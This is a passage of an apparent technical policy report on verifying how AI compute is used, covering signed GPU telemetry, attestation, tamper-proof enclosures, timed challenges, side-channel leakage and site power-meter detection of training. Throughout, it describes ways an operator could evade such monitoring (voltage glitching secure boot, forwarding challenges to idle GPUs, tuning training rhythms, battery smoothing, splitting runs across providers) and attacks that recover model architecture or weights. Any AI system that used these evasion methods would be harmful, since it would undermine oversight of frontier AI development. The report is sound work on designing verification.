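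Firmware is harder to replace because many devices use secure boot, which lets them start only code that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a common attack by someone with physical access to the chip. The attacker swaps the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make the check pass when it should fail.

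A reading may be imprecise even if no one has tampered with it. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation specifies 5% accuracy only for power readings on Fermi and Kepler, two GPU generations from the early 2010s. It gives no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter. A classifier can still work despite a constant error if it was trained on chips with the same error, but a verifier who wants to total the energy use would have to calibrate the counter first.

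### Three protections

Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold for a dedicated cluster only if its hardware provides three things:

- A tamper-resistant read path. The monitor has to get its values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware.
- An authenticated channel. A key rooted in the hardware has to sign the readings, in a way that stops the operator from sending old ones again.
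- Secure boot of the monitor. The operator must not be able to replace the monitoring program or its classifier with a version that labels everything as inference.

A signature adds little assurance unless the read path is also protected. If the monitoring program signed whatever the driver gave it, the operator could supply false values through the driver and have them validly signed.

Signed readings also need protection against replay, because the operator could resend yesterday's readings with their genuine signatures. To prevent this, the verifier usually sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip signs it together with the current reading. An old reading then fails the check because its signature doesn't cover the new nonce. Each chip also needs its own key, which nobody can copy. Otherwise the operator could pass off readings from a GPU that was serving users as readings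 from one that was training.

The third protection matters most if the classifier runs on the operator's site. If the chip signed the raw readings, the verifier could run the classifier on its own computers and would not have to trust any software on the host. But the operator might prefer to run the classifier on site, so that only its result leaves the site.

Even with all three, an operator can still send no readings. The agreement would have to treat a missing reading as a reason to investigate, and the verifier would need a list of every chip that ought to report.

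### What NVIDIA's hardware signs today

NVIDIA already supplies some of the necessary parts. Its GPUs support attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the firmware and software it is running. NVIDIA uses this in Fleet Intelligence, a free service that helps data centres monitor their GPUs. The customer installs a program on each host computer to stream power, temperature, utilisation and other telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud.

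The same program also requests the GPU's measurements of its own configuration. The GPU signs these with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values for that firmware. The check runs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail.

The signature therefore covers the state of the GPU's firmware and configuration. NVIDIA describes no signature on the telemetry, which comes from a program on a machine that the customer controls. A GPU could pass its daily integrity check while the host computer sent invented power readings. The service also supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100s in the running example belong to the older Hopper generation, so they could send telemetry but not take part in the integrity check.

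Confidential computing, another NVIDIA feature, protects a workload from the computer that hosts it. The workload runs inside a virtual machine with encrypted memory, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine. Monfared and colleagues say this mode provides "basic telemetry sealing" but doesn't guarantee an account of how the GPU's resources were used. They add that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log.

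| NVIDIA system | What it signs or protects | Does it give an outsider signed telemetry? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation | Signs measurements of firmware and configuration | No |
| Confidential computing | Attests the virtual machine and GPU, encrypts traffic between them | No, though a monitor inside the virtual machine might |
| Fleet Intelligence | Uses GPU attestation for integrity checks | NVIDIA describes no such signature |

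A verifier might be able to build a signed channel from these parts. An approved monitor would run inside the protected virtual machine, read the GPU's telemetry over the encrypted link, and sign it with a key that existed only inside that machine. Attestation would show that nobody had changed the monitor. This design was not tested in any of the telemetry experiments, and the channel would fail whenever the operator ran a GPU outside the protected mode.

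### Admission control

Instead of inferring from readings what a GPU is running, a verifier could try to control what starts. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* sets out the components of such a system, which releases the key to an encrypted model only to approved software. A verifier could use a similar system as follows:

1. The verifier reviews a software image, the package that contains a program and everything it needs, and signs it. The weights of the approved model stay encrypted.
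2. The operator starts the image in a measured virtual machine. "Measured" means that the hardware records hashes of what the machine loads.
3. The CPU and GPU produce signed evidence about the virtual machine, the image, the rules it runs under and the firmware. The evidence includes a fresh nonce.
4. A key-release service compares the evidence with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key and the software decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

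If the approved values include a hash of the weights, the evidence identifies the exact model, which telemetry, kernel logs and power measurements can't do. The operator therefore can't substitute another model with the same architecture.

But it proves much less about the rest of the cluster. NVIDIA's design suits a company that wants to run its secret model on a host it doesn't trust. In the running example, the operator probably owns the model and already has the weights, so it can run them without asking anyone for a key. It can also train a new model in an ordinary session on a GPU that never requests a key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise notes that protected environments in general make records harder to falsify but don't stop a developer from running other software.

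The evidence also describes the virtual machine mainly as it was at launch. If the approved image contains a general-purpose Python environment, the operator could start it correctly and then give it a training script. Control-flow attestation would address part of this problem. *Technical Options* describes another approach, from EQTY Lab, a company that works on verifiable AI records. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the initial software, and a further key signs any code or data that the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the full log can check it but also sees the developer's code and data.

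Physical attacks are another gap. Monfared and colleagues report that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks from the protections of its confidential computing. They cite a 2025 attack, TEE.fail, that broke protected environments cheaply by inserting a device into the connection between a processor and its memory. The operator of a dedicated cluster could do this in private, while a cloud customer would find it hard to do in a provider's building.

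### Hardware that treats its owner as a suspect

Chip security normally protects a machine's owner from outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that in governance the attacker may be the user, who has unlimited time alone with the chip. Existing security components might not withstand attacks under those conditions. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs elaborate cooling.

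O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that meters its own activity and signs the totals. Clock cycles are a popular unit because they are easy to count and relatively hard to falsify. But they set only an upper limit on the arithmetic performed, because the clock also ticks while the chip waits for data. For an A100 at its top speed, that limit is about 221,000 16-bit operations per cycle.

A meter can be combined with a licence that blocks unauthorised work on the chip. In one design, a regulator signs a licence for a set amount of computation on one chip. The chip checks the signature, the device number and a serial number that must be higher than the last, so the owner can't forge a licence, use it on another chip or use it twice. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. *Technical Options* suggests that a regulator could issue the next licence only after seeing evidence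 of compliant use. This would fix the main weakness of admission control, since a GPU that never reported would eventually stop working.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, a sealed enclosure for each AI chip or group of chips, with a small "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. This processor would check the data and instructions passing through it against agreed rules and sign a short statement such as "this model used less than a certain amount of compute". If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip. The design would be open source, so that rival governments could inspect it for back doors.

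*Technical Options*, the second part of the same study, compares four places to put these functions.

| Where the function goes | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a protected environment | Fastest to deploy | Weak against physical attack |
| Firmware update | Could work on existing chips | The manufacturer has to sign it, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Added component, such as a new network card | Another company could make it | Easier to detach or deceive |
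| The chip or its circuit board | Best access to data, hardest to bypass | Takes years |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the last option would take one to four years to reach all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. They wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027. By their estimate, even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, older chips would remain useful for frontier work until at least the end of 2028.

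A firmware update looks like the quickest way to get signed telemetry. NVIDIA GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and one group of them can access everything on the chip, including its memory. NVIDIA would have to establish whether these processors have the capacity and security to sign a continuous stream of readings.

How strong the enclosure needs to be depends on its purpose. An enclosure used to verify past use only has to show signs of tampering, because an operator could hardly open thousands of them without an inspector finding one that had been opened. An enclosure used to enforce rules on future use has to disable the chip before an attacker gets in. In April 2025, four devices on the market had the top rating of the American standard for tamper protection, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. However, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably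 defeat the best enclosures available.

Self-destruction also means that honest operators would lose GPUs to false alarms. If, for illustration, each enclosure raised a false alarm only once a century, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose about two a week, on top of ordinary failures. O'Gara and colleagues therefore expect buyers to demand very high reliability.

### Timed challenges without trusted counters

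Monfared and colleagues trust neither the host computer nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If other work is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer should arrive late. The researchers tested four kinds of problem.

| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What a late answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until one gives a sufficiently small hash | Something else is using the GPU's cores and memory |
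| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, where each step needs the previous result | Its general-purpose cores are busy |
| Matrix puzzle | Solve a search problem built on large matrix multiplications | Its tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic, are busy |
| Memory residency | Hash a large block of random data that it must keep in its own memory | The block is no longer there |

In the tests on a T4, an older data-centre GPU, proof-of-work puzzles took longer when a language model ran at the same time, and a model with 7 billion parameters delayed them more than one with 1.1 billion. Finding a solution depends on luck, so the times varied widely even on an idle chip, and the verifier needs many samples. Delay functions gave much steadier times. On an H100, larger language models slowed the matrix puzzles more.

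The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues stored a 60-gigabyte block in an H100's memory and sent challenges at random intervals of at most two minutes. When they moved the block to the host computer's memory, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer, and the two sets of response times didn't overlap. A language model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block out of the GPU's memory, which also caused a visible delay.

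This test barely affected power draw or the speed of a language model running on the same chip, while the other three noticeably affected both. However, its memory block leaves only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes for legitimate work.

The puzzles run on the operator's own hardware, so the operator could forward them to an idle GPU of the same type. Monfared and colleagues' method would not detect this, because the tiny rounding differences it relies on identify only the model of GPU. If a verifier sent puzzles to 100 of the 10,000 GPUs at a time, the operator could keep 100 free to answer them all and train on others. It could also pause hidden work until it had answered. Constant puzzles would leave no time to resume that work, but would also take capacity from the declared service.

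The memory test is harder to cheat in this way. If each GPU had to hold a different 60-gigabyte block, an 80-gigabyte spare could stand in for only one other GPU. Copying a block back from the host on demand would take about half a second even at the connection's full rated speed of 128 gigabytes a second, which is long enough for the test to detect.

However, neither kind of challenge identifies the work that caused a delay, because declared inference competes for the chip just as hidden training does. The running example's GPUs also need most of their memory to serve a large model, so the verifier couldn't reserve 60 gigabytes on each. Even if it could, 1,000 GPUs with 20 gigabytes free would have 20 terabytes in total, enough to hold the training state of a trillion-parameter model, although the limited memory would probably slow the run. The test seems better suited to GPUs that an operator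 declares idle. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no false-positive or detection rates, so the test's error rates are unknown.

### Who would build it

Several of these steps can be taken only by the chip maker. Secure boot, which keeps an operator from replacing the firmware, also keeps a regulator from adding signed telemetry without the manufacturer's help. An outside company could, however, build a network card or, as the power experiments showed, a sensor that does not rely on the chip's software.

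NVIDIA currently has little commercial reason to help. Its largest customers are the companies that a verifier would monitor, and they can increasingly buy from other suppliers or use their own chips. When NVIDIA announced its fleet service, it stressed that customers would choose whether to install it and would manage the data themselves. It also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. A signed report that the owner can't alter would be hard to reconcile with those statements.

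The history of the Clipper chip gives chip makers another reason for caution. The US government promoted the chip in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting agencies with legal authority listen in. O'Gara and colleagues write that privacy objections and technical flaws kept it from wide use.

But chip sellers and AI developers also have some incentives to support verification. If export controls were narrower for verifiable chips, sellers could reach more countries. NVIDIA could also catch customers who break its terms by building AI clusters out of cheaper gaming cards. Developers want better protection for their model weights, and the same hardware would provide much of it. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would accept 1% to 2% in extra cost ordinarily and about 5% if a regulation required it.

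Petrie and colleagues expected demand for model security and American export controls to drive the first deployments. They based this partly on the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules from January 2025 that included security requirements for data centres abroad. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. Governments could still create demand by requiring tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy themselves. They would first need a standard to put in the contract, and no suitable one existed for AI chips when Petrie and colleagues wrote.

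## What the signals reveal about private models and data

An operator that accepts sensors it can't alter will want to know what else they disclose. Even if the readings contain no weights, prompts or training data, somebody may be able to infer secrets from them. The MIT Supercloud classifiers, for example, recognised a model's architecture from ordinary GPU sensors. Advocates of monitoring usually say that the readings don't contain the secrets themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* calls telemetry privacy-preserving, and Heim and colleagues base their scheme on information they consider non-confidential.

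Security researchers have tried to extract secrets about private models and data, and their experiments are the best evidence of what a verifier's instruments could reveal. In most of these experiments, they tried to recover a model's architecture, which is the type, order and size of its layers.

### Reading a network's layers from outside

In the best-known demonstration, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), researchers put a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and sampled it 47,000 times a second. The GPU idles briefly between operations, so the signal drops sharply at each boundary. The researchers recorded signals from 500 networks whose layers they knew, and trained a classifier to label each moment of the signal with the operation that produced it. They used further models to estimate each layer's dimensions, then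 adjusted the estimates so that every layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

The attack recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 new networks. On average, correcting a recovered sequence took edits equal to about 12% of its length. None of the networks was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The attack worked best when the attacker had trained the classifier on the same type of GPU as the target's. With a classifier trained on other types, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%, depending on how similar those GPUs were to the target's.

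A newer attack works without access to the machine. A GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves, and memory activity changes their strength. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recorded the waves with an antenna and a receiver that fit in a backpack, then reduced the recordings to 10,000 samples a second. They tested the attack across five consumer GPUs and 260 unfamiliar networks, including transformers. From a metre away, it identified the layer type correctly for 97.6% of the signal and got 94.0% of the layer dimensions right. At five metres, it still labelled about 87% of the signal correctly, and it also worked through a concrete wall.

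These tests used one GPU in a desktop computer. Xiao and colleagues leave models that run across several GPUs to future work, and suggest that an attacker would need several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals. Separating them would probably be much harder in a hall with thousands of GPUs.

The attack is still relevant to treaties, because some proposals would have inspectors live on site. An inspector with a hidden receiver could collect more than the official instruments record. Restricting the official probe's data would protect the operator only if the operator also controlled what inspectors carried and how close they came to the machines.

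### Identifying a model from its kernels

Kernel metadata is more revealing. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler, to collect summary statistics for each kernel, such as the number of calls and the average running time. The main test covered 60 models, nearly all for recognising images. A random forest identified the right model every time from the kernel readings.

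Three readings, all running times of two common kernels, were enough to identify the model with almost perfect accuracy. The profiles didn't record the order in which kernels ran, so a verifier wouldn't protect the architecture by keeping only totals. Accuracy fell when the researchers trained the classifiers on data from one type of GPU and tested them on another. The best classifier then picked the right model 71% to 75% of the time, but the right family of models about 96% of the time.

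Anwar and colleagues also tried to identify a model's architecture using only clock speeds, temperature and power, which are close to what NVML reports. Their classifier was 61.3% accurate, compared with less than 2% for guessing. They warn that it overfitted and may have learned the conditions of the experiment instead. The result is therefore weak evidence that coarse telemetry leaks architecture, but it counts against the claim that nothing can be learned from such telemetry.

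This attack can only identify models that the attacker has already profiled. It might show that a company had built its product on a particular open model, but it couldn't describe a new architecture. A full kernel log could reveal one directly. WAVE's calculation, which tests a claim about a model's size, would also give the model's dimensions to someone who had no claim to test. In the earlier training example, the launch dimensions show that each step processes 32,768 tokens. If the log also showed 100,000 optimiser updates, a rival would know that the run used about 3.3 billion tokens.

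### Weights and users' text

Extracting the weights takes far more effort. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. They held a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano and sampled it 20 billion times a second, 2,000 times the rate of the H200 power recordings. They also chose the network's inputs so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. Even then, they typically needed 100,000 or more recordings, although combining several measurements of the same weight cut this to about 10,000 in one case.

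A verifier's current probe on a power cable seems very unlikely to reveal a whole frontier model, because the model has billions of weights and the cable smooths out most of the detail that this attack uses. However, Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has an open model may want only the small matrices added to it by LoRA fine-tuning. In an exploratory test with an antenna, they found that changing a single weight in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, had a statistically detectable effect on the radio signal, though detecting an effect is much easier than working out the weight's value.

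Prompt content usually has little effect on slow signals. Maia and colleagues found that their signal changed with the size of the input but not with its values, which fits Scher and Thiergart's expectation. Data values did affect Kimpson and colleagues' energy measurements, but those included extreme cases, such as multiplying zeros, which differ far more than two ordinary prompts do.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more worrying exception. They send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and the choice of experts depends on the text. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites two studies that reconstruct users' text from these choices, one of them co-written by Kulp. A detailed kernel log might show how many tokens went to each expert. These totals would reveal little about any one user if the server processed many users' tokens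 together, but they could reveal more about a prompt processed alone. A verifier therefore can't assume that kernel metadata contains no user content just because it omits the data being processed.

### Why precision and disclosure go together

If a signal lets a verifier tell two programs apart, anyone else who obtains it can do the same. In general, the more precisely a raw signal identifies the approved work, the more it can disclose about that work. Labelling a window as training or not training conveys at most one bit, while picking one model from 60 equally likely candidates conveys log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits.

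| Signal | What it can help verify | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry read once a second | Whether a GPU is training, and how busy it is | Work schedules, and sometimes which known architecture is running |
| Kernel metadata | Which functions ran, in what order and at what size | Architecture, batch size, length of a training run, possibly some user text |
| High-rate current | Whether a GPU is training, and whether its work matches a recording | Type, order and size of layers |
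| Network records | Whether outputs match declared work, and whether anything undeclared left the servers | Prompts and answers if the verifier sees the traffic, or only its volume and timing if it sees hashes |

The relation applies to raw signals, but a verdict based on them can reveal much less. If the operator's device compares a signal with a reference and reports only whether they match, the report conveys at most one bit, however detailed the signal was. Similarly, a hash identifies a program exactly without revealing its code, although anyone who already has a copy of the program can recognise it from the hash.

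### Who a leak would harm

For a cloud customer, the main danger is who receives the readings. The provider already has many of them, but it may also be a competitor or a competitor's partner. A start-up might reasonably object if a regulation required its provider to collect kernel profiles as well. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments.

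A laboratory with algorithmic secrets has more to lose from kernel logs and high-rate current measurements. A rival could learn how the laboratory arranged its model's layers or how long it trained the model, and copy choices that took many expensive experiments to find. Knowing the architecture also helps people attack the model. Xiao and colleagues altered images to fool five image classifiers whose internals the attacker couldn't see. When they designed the alterations using the architecture recovered from radio signals, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on average on one set of images, compared with 31% when they used a mixture of standard architectures.

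A state with classified work might object even to readings that a company would be willing to publish. An hourly total would be enough to show a sudden increase in a military cluster's activity, which could warn a rival of an operation. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to re-screen old records with better methods, but a rival that had stored detailed recordings could do the same years later.

### What protection costs

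The proposed protections differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Protection | Cost to verification | Effect on leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | Measured: about two points of accuracy at 1/256 of the original rate | Not measured for a verifier's probe |
| Processing on site and releasing only a verdict | Not measured | Proposed only |
| A detector that both sides can inspect | Partly measured: 43% to 87% detection when evaders had studied an earlier version | Proposed only |
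| Extra work that masks the signal | Not measured | Measured on one older GPU |

A verifier loses little by lowering the sampling rate, but doing so may not protect the model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked at 38,000 samples a second. Maia and colleagues recovered layers at 47,000, and Xiao and colleagues, with a different signal, at 10,000. Largely the same slow fluctuations seem to reveal both training and architecture. A lower rate should still protect the weights, since the attack on them relied on much faster measurements.

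The operator would also have to make sure that the verifier didn't secretly sample faster than agreed. A filter between the probe and the recorder could physically remove the fast fluctuations, and the operator could test it.

None of these studies measured both verification and leakage on the same recordings. Other researchers could do this with the recordings Gargiulo and Kulp have published, which cover 17 language models. At each sampling rate, they could test how well one classifier detects training and how well another identifies the model. The results would show whether any rate is useful to a verifier but not to a spy.

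Processing the signal on site would reduce the released data far more. A one-bit label for each of 10,000 GPUs every 30 seconds would total 3.6 megabytes a day, compared with about 66 terabytes of raw current recordings at the lowest rate. The labels would still reveal the cluster's schedule. A single daily verdict for the whole cluster would hide the schedule, but the verifier wouldn't know which GPUs to investigate if there was a violation.

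The verifier would also be unable to check the raw signal after an alarm or reanalyse it with a better classifier. The operator could keep the recordings under seal for such cases, but opening them would disclose the information the arrangement was meant to protect.

The operator would have to trust the device that produces the labels. A rigged device could use them to smuggle out other information, and 3.6 megabytes can hold the text of several novels. Replay servers carry the same risk. The operator knows what its GPUs were doing, so it could check the labels before release and object if too many were wrong. But at a 3% error rate, a rigged device could still hide a message in what looked like ordinary mistakes.

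Letting both sides inspect the detector would address this suspicion but make evasion easier. A compromise would be to publish the hardware design and the rules for releasing data but keep the classifier's settings secret. The operator would then know how much information could leave, but not exactly what the classifier detects. A government worried about espionage might not accept this compromise.

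An operator could also mask its signals by running extra work. Maia and colleagues ran unrelated programs on the GPU during their attack, and its accuracy fell below 50% once those programs used 45% to 50% of the GPU. Anwar and colleagues suggest dummy computations and random scheduling but did not test either. Such masking would use a lot of compute, and a signature check would flag it as undeclared work. If the operator declared the dummy work in advance, the verifier would have to accept a noisier reference, which could make hidden training harder to detect.

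## From one GPU to a whole cluster

On a single GPU, Kimpson's signature check raised one false alarm in 8.35 idle hours. If all 10,000 GPUs in the running example were idle and behaved the same way, inspectors would get about 1,200 false alarms an hour. His upper limit for decode is 6.3 false alarms an hour on one GPU, which would mean up to 63,000 an hour across the cluster. The limit is high because he tested the check on less than half an hour of declared decode. If false alarms come at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3.

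The true rate may be far lower, and the same formula gives the amount of testing needed to find out. Suppose inspectors could tolerate one false alarm a day from the whole cluster. They would need about 720,000 GPU-hours of honest work without an alarm to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. That would take 82 years on one GPU but three days on 10,000. A large cluster is therefore the only practical place to measure the rate, provided the verifier can be sure the operator is honest for those three days.

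### Adding up flags from many GPUs

Inspectors can use the total number of flags across a cluster instead of investigating each one. The telemetry classifier has a false-positive rate of 3% and detects the hardest disguise 43% of the time. At those rates, an honest cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 300 flags in any 30-second window. If 1,000 of the GPUs were secretly training under that disguise, the total would be about 700. When errors on different GPUs are independent, an honest cluster's total has a standard deviation of only 17, so chance would practically never produce 700 flags.

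But the GPUs in this cluster run the same model on the same software, and their load rises and falls together. If ρ is the correlation between errors on any two GPUs, the standard deviation for n GPUs with a false-positive rate of p is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 17 to 171. The 400 extra flags are then 2.3 standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance in roughly one window in a hundred, or about 29 times a day. At that correlation, 10,000 GPUs provide only as much evidence as 99 independent ones, and adding more GPUs could never raise that number above 100.

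A shift that affects every GPU at once is worse. If a software update raised the false-positive rate from 3% to 7%, an honest cluster would also produce 700 flags. Kimpson recorded a shift of this kind on one chip. His check flagged 9% of the idle windows from the calibration day, but only 0.1% from the day before.

The verifier could still look at which GPUs the flags come from. An update would raise the count slightly on every GPU, while a hidden run that stayed on the same 1,000 GPUs would raise it a lot on those. To avoid this, an operator could move the run around the cluster so that every GPU spent a tenth of its time training. Each GPU's daily total would then look the same as after an update, but the flags would still come from about 1,000 GPUs at any moment. Moving the run would also take time.

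### Why a large run can be easier to see

In a training run on many GPUs, each GPU waits for the others to finish computing before they combine their gradients. GPUs draw more power while computing than while communicating, so their power draw rises and falls together and the fluctuations add up. If each of 1,000 GPUs draws 200 watts less during communication, the site's power draw drops by 200 kilowatts.

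Power fluctuations on GPUs that serve separate users mostly cancel out. If 9,000 GPUs each fluctuated independently by 200 watts, their total would fluctuate by about 200 × √9,000 watts, or 19 kilowatts. If each copy of the served model ran on eight GPUs that fluctuated together, the total fluctuation would rise to 54 kilowatts, still about a quarter of the swing from training.

Network traffic follows the same periodic pattern. A model with 70 billion parameters has about 140 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each, and ordinary training exchanges a similar amount at every step. Serving also requires traffic among the GPUs that hold one copy of the model, but separate copies don't need to exchange gradients. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a verifier could recognise frontier training by its number of chips, its steady near-peak throughput and its communication patterns, and could measure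 some of these at network switches. Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised multi-GPU training at rates of at least 99.6%, which is consistent with this suggestion, but their machines had no more than eight GPUs.

### Finding the rhythm of training at a site's power meter

Kimpson and colleagues found that a power reading only weakly limits how much hidden work a machine could be doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, they ask instead whether a meter on a whole data centre can reveal what kind of work is running. They had no measurements from such a site, so they simulated them.

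In the simulation, a training step takes about a second. The GPUs compute for 55% to 80% of that time, and power falls by about 30% while they communicate. Inference has no fixed rhythm because the server keeps adding and removing requests. One main workload accounts for 90% of the site's peak AI power, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background. The detector must determine whether the main workload is training or inference.

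This would be simple if training kept a constant rhythm. In practice, an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, the Viterbi tracker, which can follow a rhythm as it changes:

1. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the rest.
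3. It finds the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest frequencies without jumping around too much.
4. It flags the five minutes as training if the path's score exceeds a threshold.

The score is

V = (total prominence along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of frames

Prominence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's power to the median power in that frame, and a jump to the next frequency counts as 1. Random fluctuations can make a frequency prominent in any one frame, but they rarely produce a smooth path. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

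With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest five-minute windows, the tracker detected all undisguised training when the training's rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5. A test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training when the rhythm didn't wander, but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

The meter can be quite basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, so the telemetry in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments would be too slow for this method.

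### One decision for the whole site

A site meter also avoids much of the false-alarm problem, because it produces one stream of evidence instead of 10,000. The tracker would still flag about three honest windows a day at a rate of 1%, so the researchers combine the windows before raising an alarm. For each window, they calculate p, approximately the share of honest windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a measure of evidence:

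e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplies these values as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical honest window, with p at 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71, while a window with p at 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The highest possible value in the experiment was about 35, so two windows in a row near that value could trigger an alarm within ten minutes. If honest windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms.

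The best disguise the researchers found, which varies the amount of work in each step, still evaded detection in 13% of day-long runs. Longer monitoring would hardly lower that rate, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence didn't grow on average, so the test wouldn't catch them however long it ran. The least detectable runs had a rhythm of about 0.9 to 1.3 cycles a second, and an operator who knew how the detector worked could choose a rhythm in that range.

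Multiplying the evidence from each window also compounds any persistent error. If equipment at an honest site produced a steady rhythm, every window would count as evidence of training and the product would soon pass 1,000. Ordinary inference could cause the same problem. The researchers simulated five kinds of non-training load, including inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and tested three classifiers that used more features than the tracker alone. Each classifier mislabelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Servers that only do prefill, or that process a large batch of stored requests, may have a similar rhythm.

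A verifier could keep a list of each site's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with known instrument noise. But an operator who knew the list could time its training to match one of the ignored rhythms.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated training is more realistic than the simulated inference. Its parameters come from an earlier model based on published measurements, though that model's developers could compare it only loosely with real sites because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. The researchers designed the inference model themselves and did not check it against recordings. They deliberately made it noisy by treating all the inference as one server instead of many servers whose fluctuations would partly cancel out. This probably makes detection harder than it would be at a real site.

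In another respect the test is easier than the running example, because the simulated operator replaces nearly all of its inference with training. The operator in the example would keep serving on 9,000 GPUs and train on 1,000. The researchers also reduced the main training run to as little as 20% of the site's AI power, and the tracker still detected every run. But they filled the rest with small training and fine-tuning jobs, so they did not test a small run beside a large amount of inference.

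They also did not simulate an operator with batteries or similar storage between the GPUs and the meter. The storage could supply power during each compute phase and recharge during each communication phase, leaving the meter reading flat. Operators may install storage anyway, because the power swings from training can disturb the electricity grid. The verifier could put the meter between the storage and the GPUs. But if the storage were inside the racks, this would require many meters close to the chips instead of one simple measurement of the whole site.

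The researchers next plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware. Testing a single chip wouldn't be enough, because it has no other GPUs to wait for. On one A100, the rhythm of training changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

### Training split between sites or providers

An operator can avoid appearing to use a large cluster by splitting the work across several small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a bank deposit into smaller sums to avoid reporting rules. A developer could run the stages of training one after another at different providers, passing on the partly trained weights each time. It could also train at several providers at once and combine the results periodically. With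 either method, it could also disguise the work as inference or a scientific simulation.

Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect all of these, given the following assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training;
- these providers record basic measurements of every job and verify their customers' identities;
- they report large jobs to each other or to a central body;
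- a developer wants its model within about 18 months.

If a customer divided a run of 10^26 operations into ten equal jobs at ten providers, each provider would see only 10^25 operations, but a central register of the customer's training jobs could show the total. Seferis and Fist would consider the register a success if evasion stretched training to three years or more, because the resulting model would be out of date, though they don't claim that it would stop a patient developer.

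The register's total is accurate only if providers classify jobs correctly. If a provider records a training job as inference, the total omits that job. Rahman and Tajdari say this defence "collapses" if customers can disguise their training from each host, and they present their classifier as a foundation for it. A company that ran a lot of inference could also exceed the threshold only because providers mislabelled that inference as training.

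The argument is strongest for the largest runs. Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly argues that so few companies own enough hardware that monitoring them would be fairly easy. But reaching the proposed treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations takes only about 1,000 H100s running for 54 days. Many more companies could supply those, and the register would have to include all of them. It would also have to cover companies in different countries. Seferis and Fist consider international coordination the main obstacle, and rival governments may not want to share customer records.

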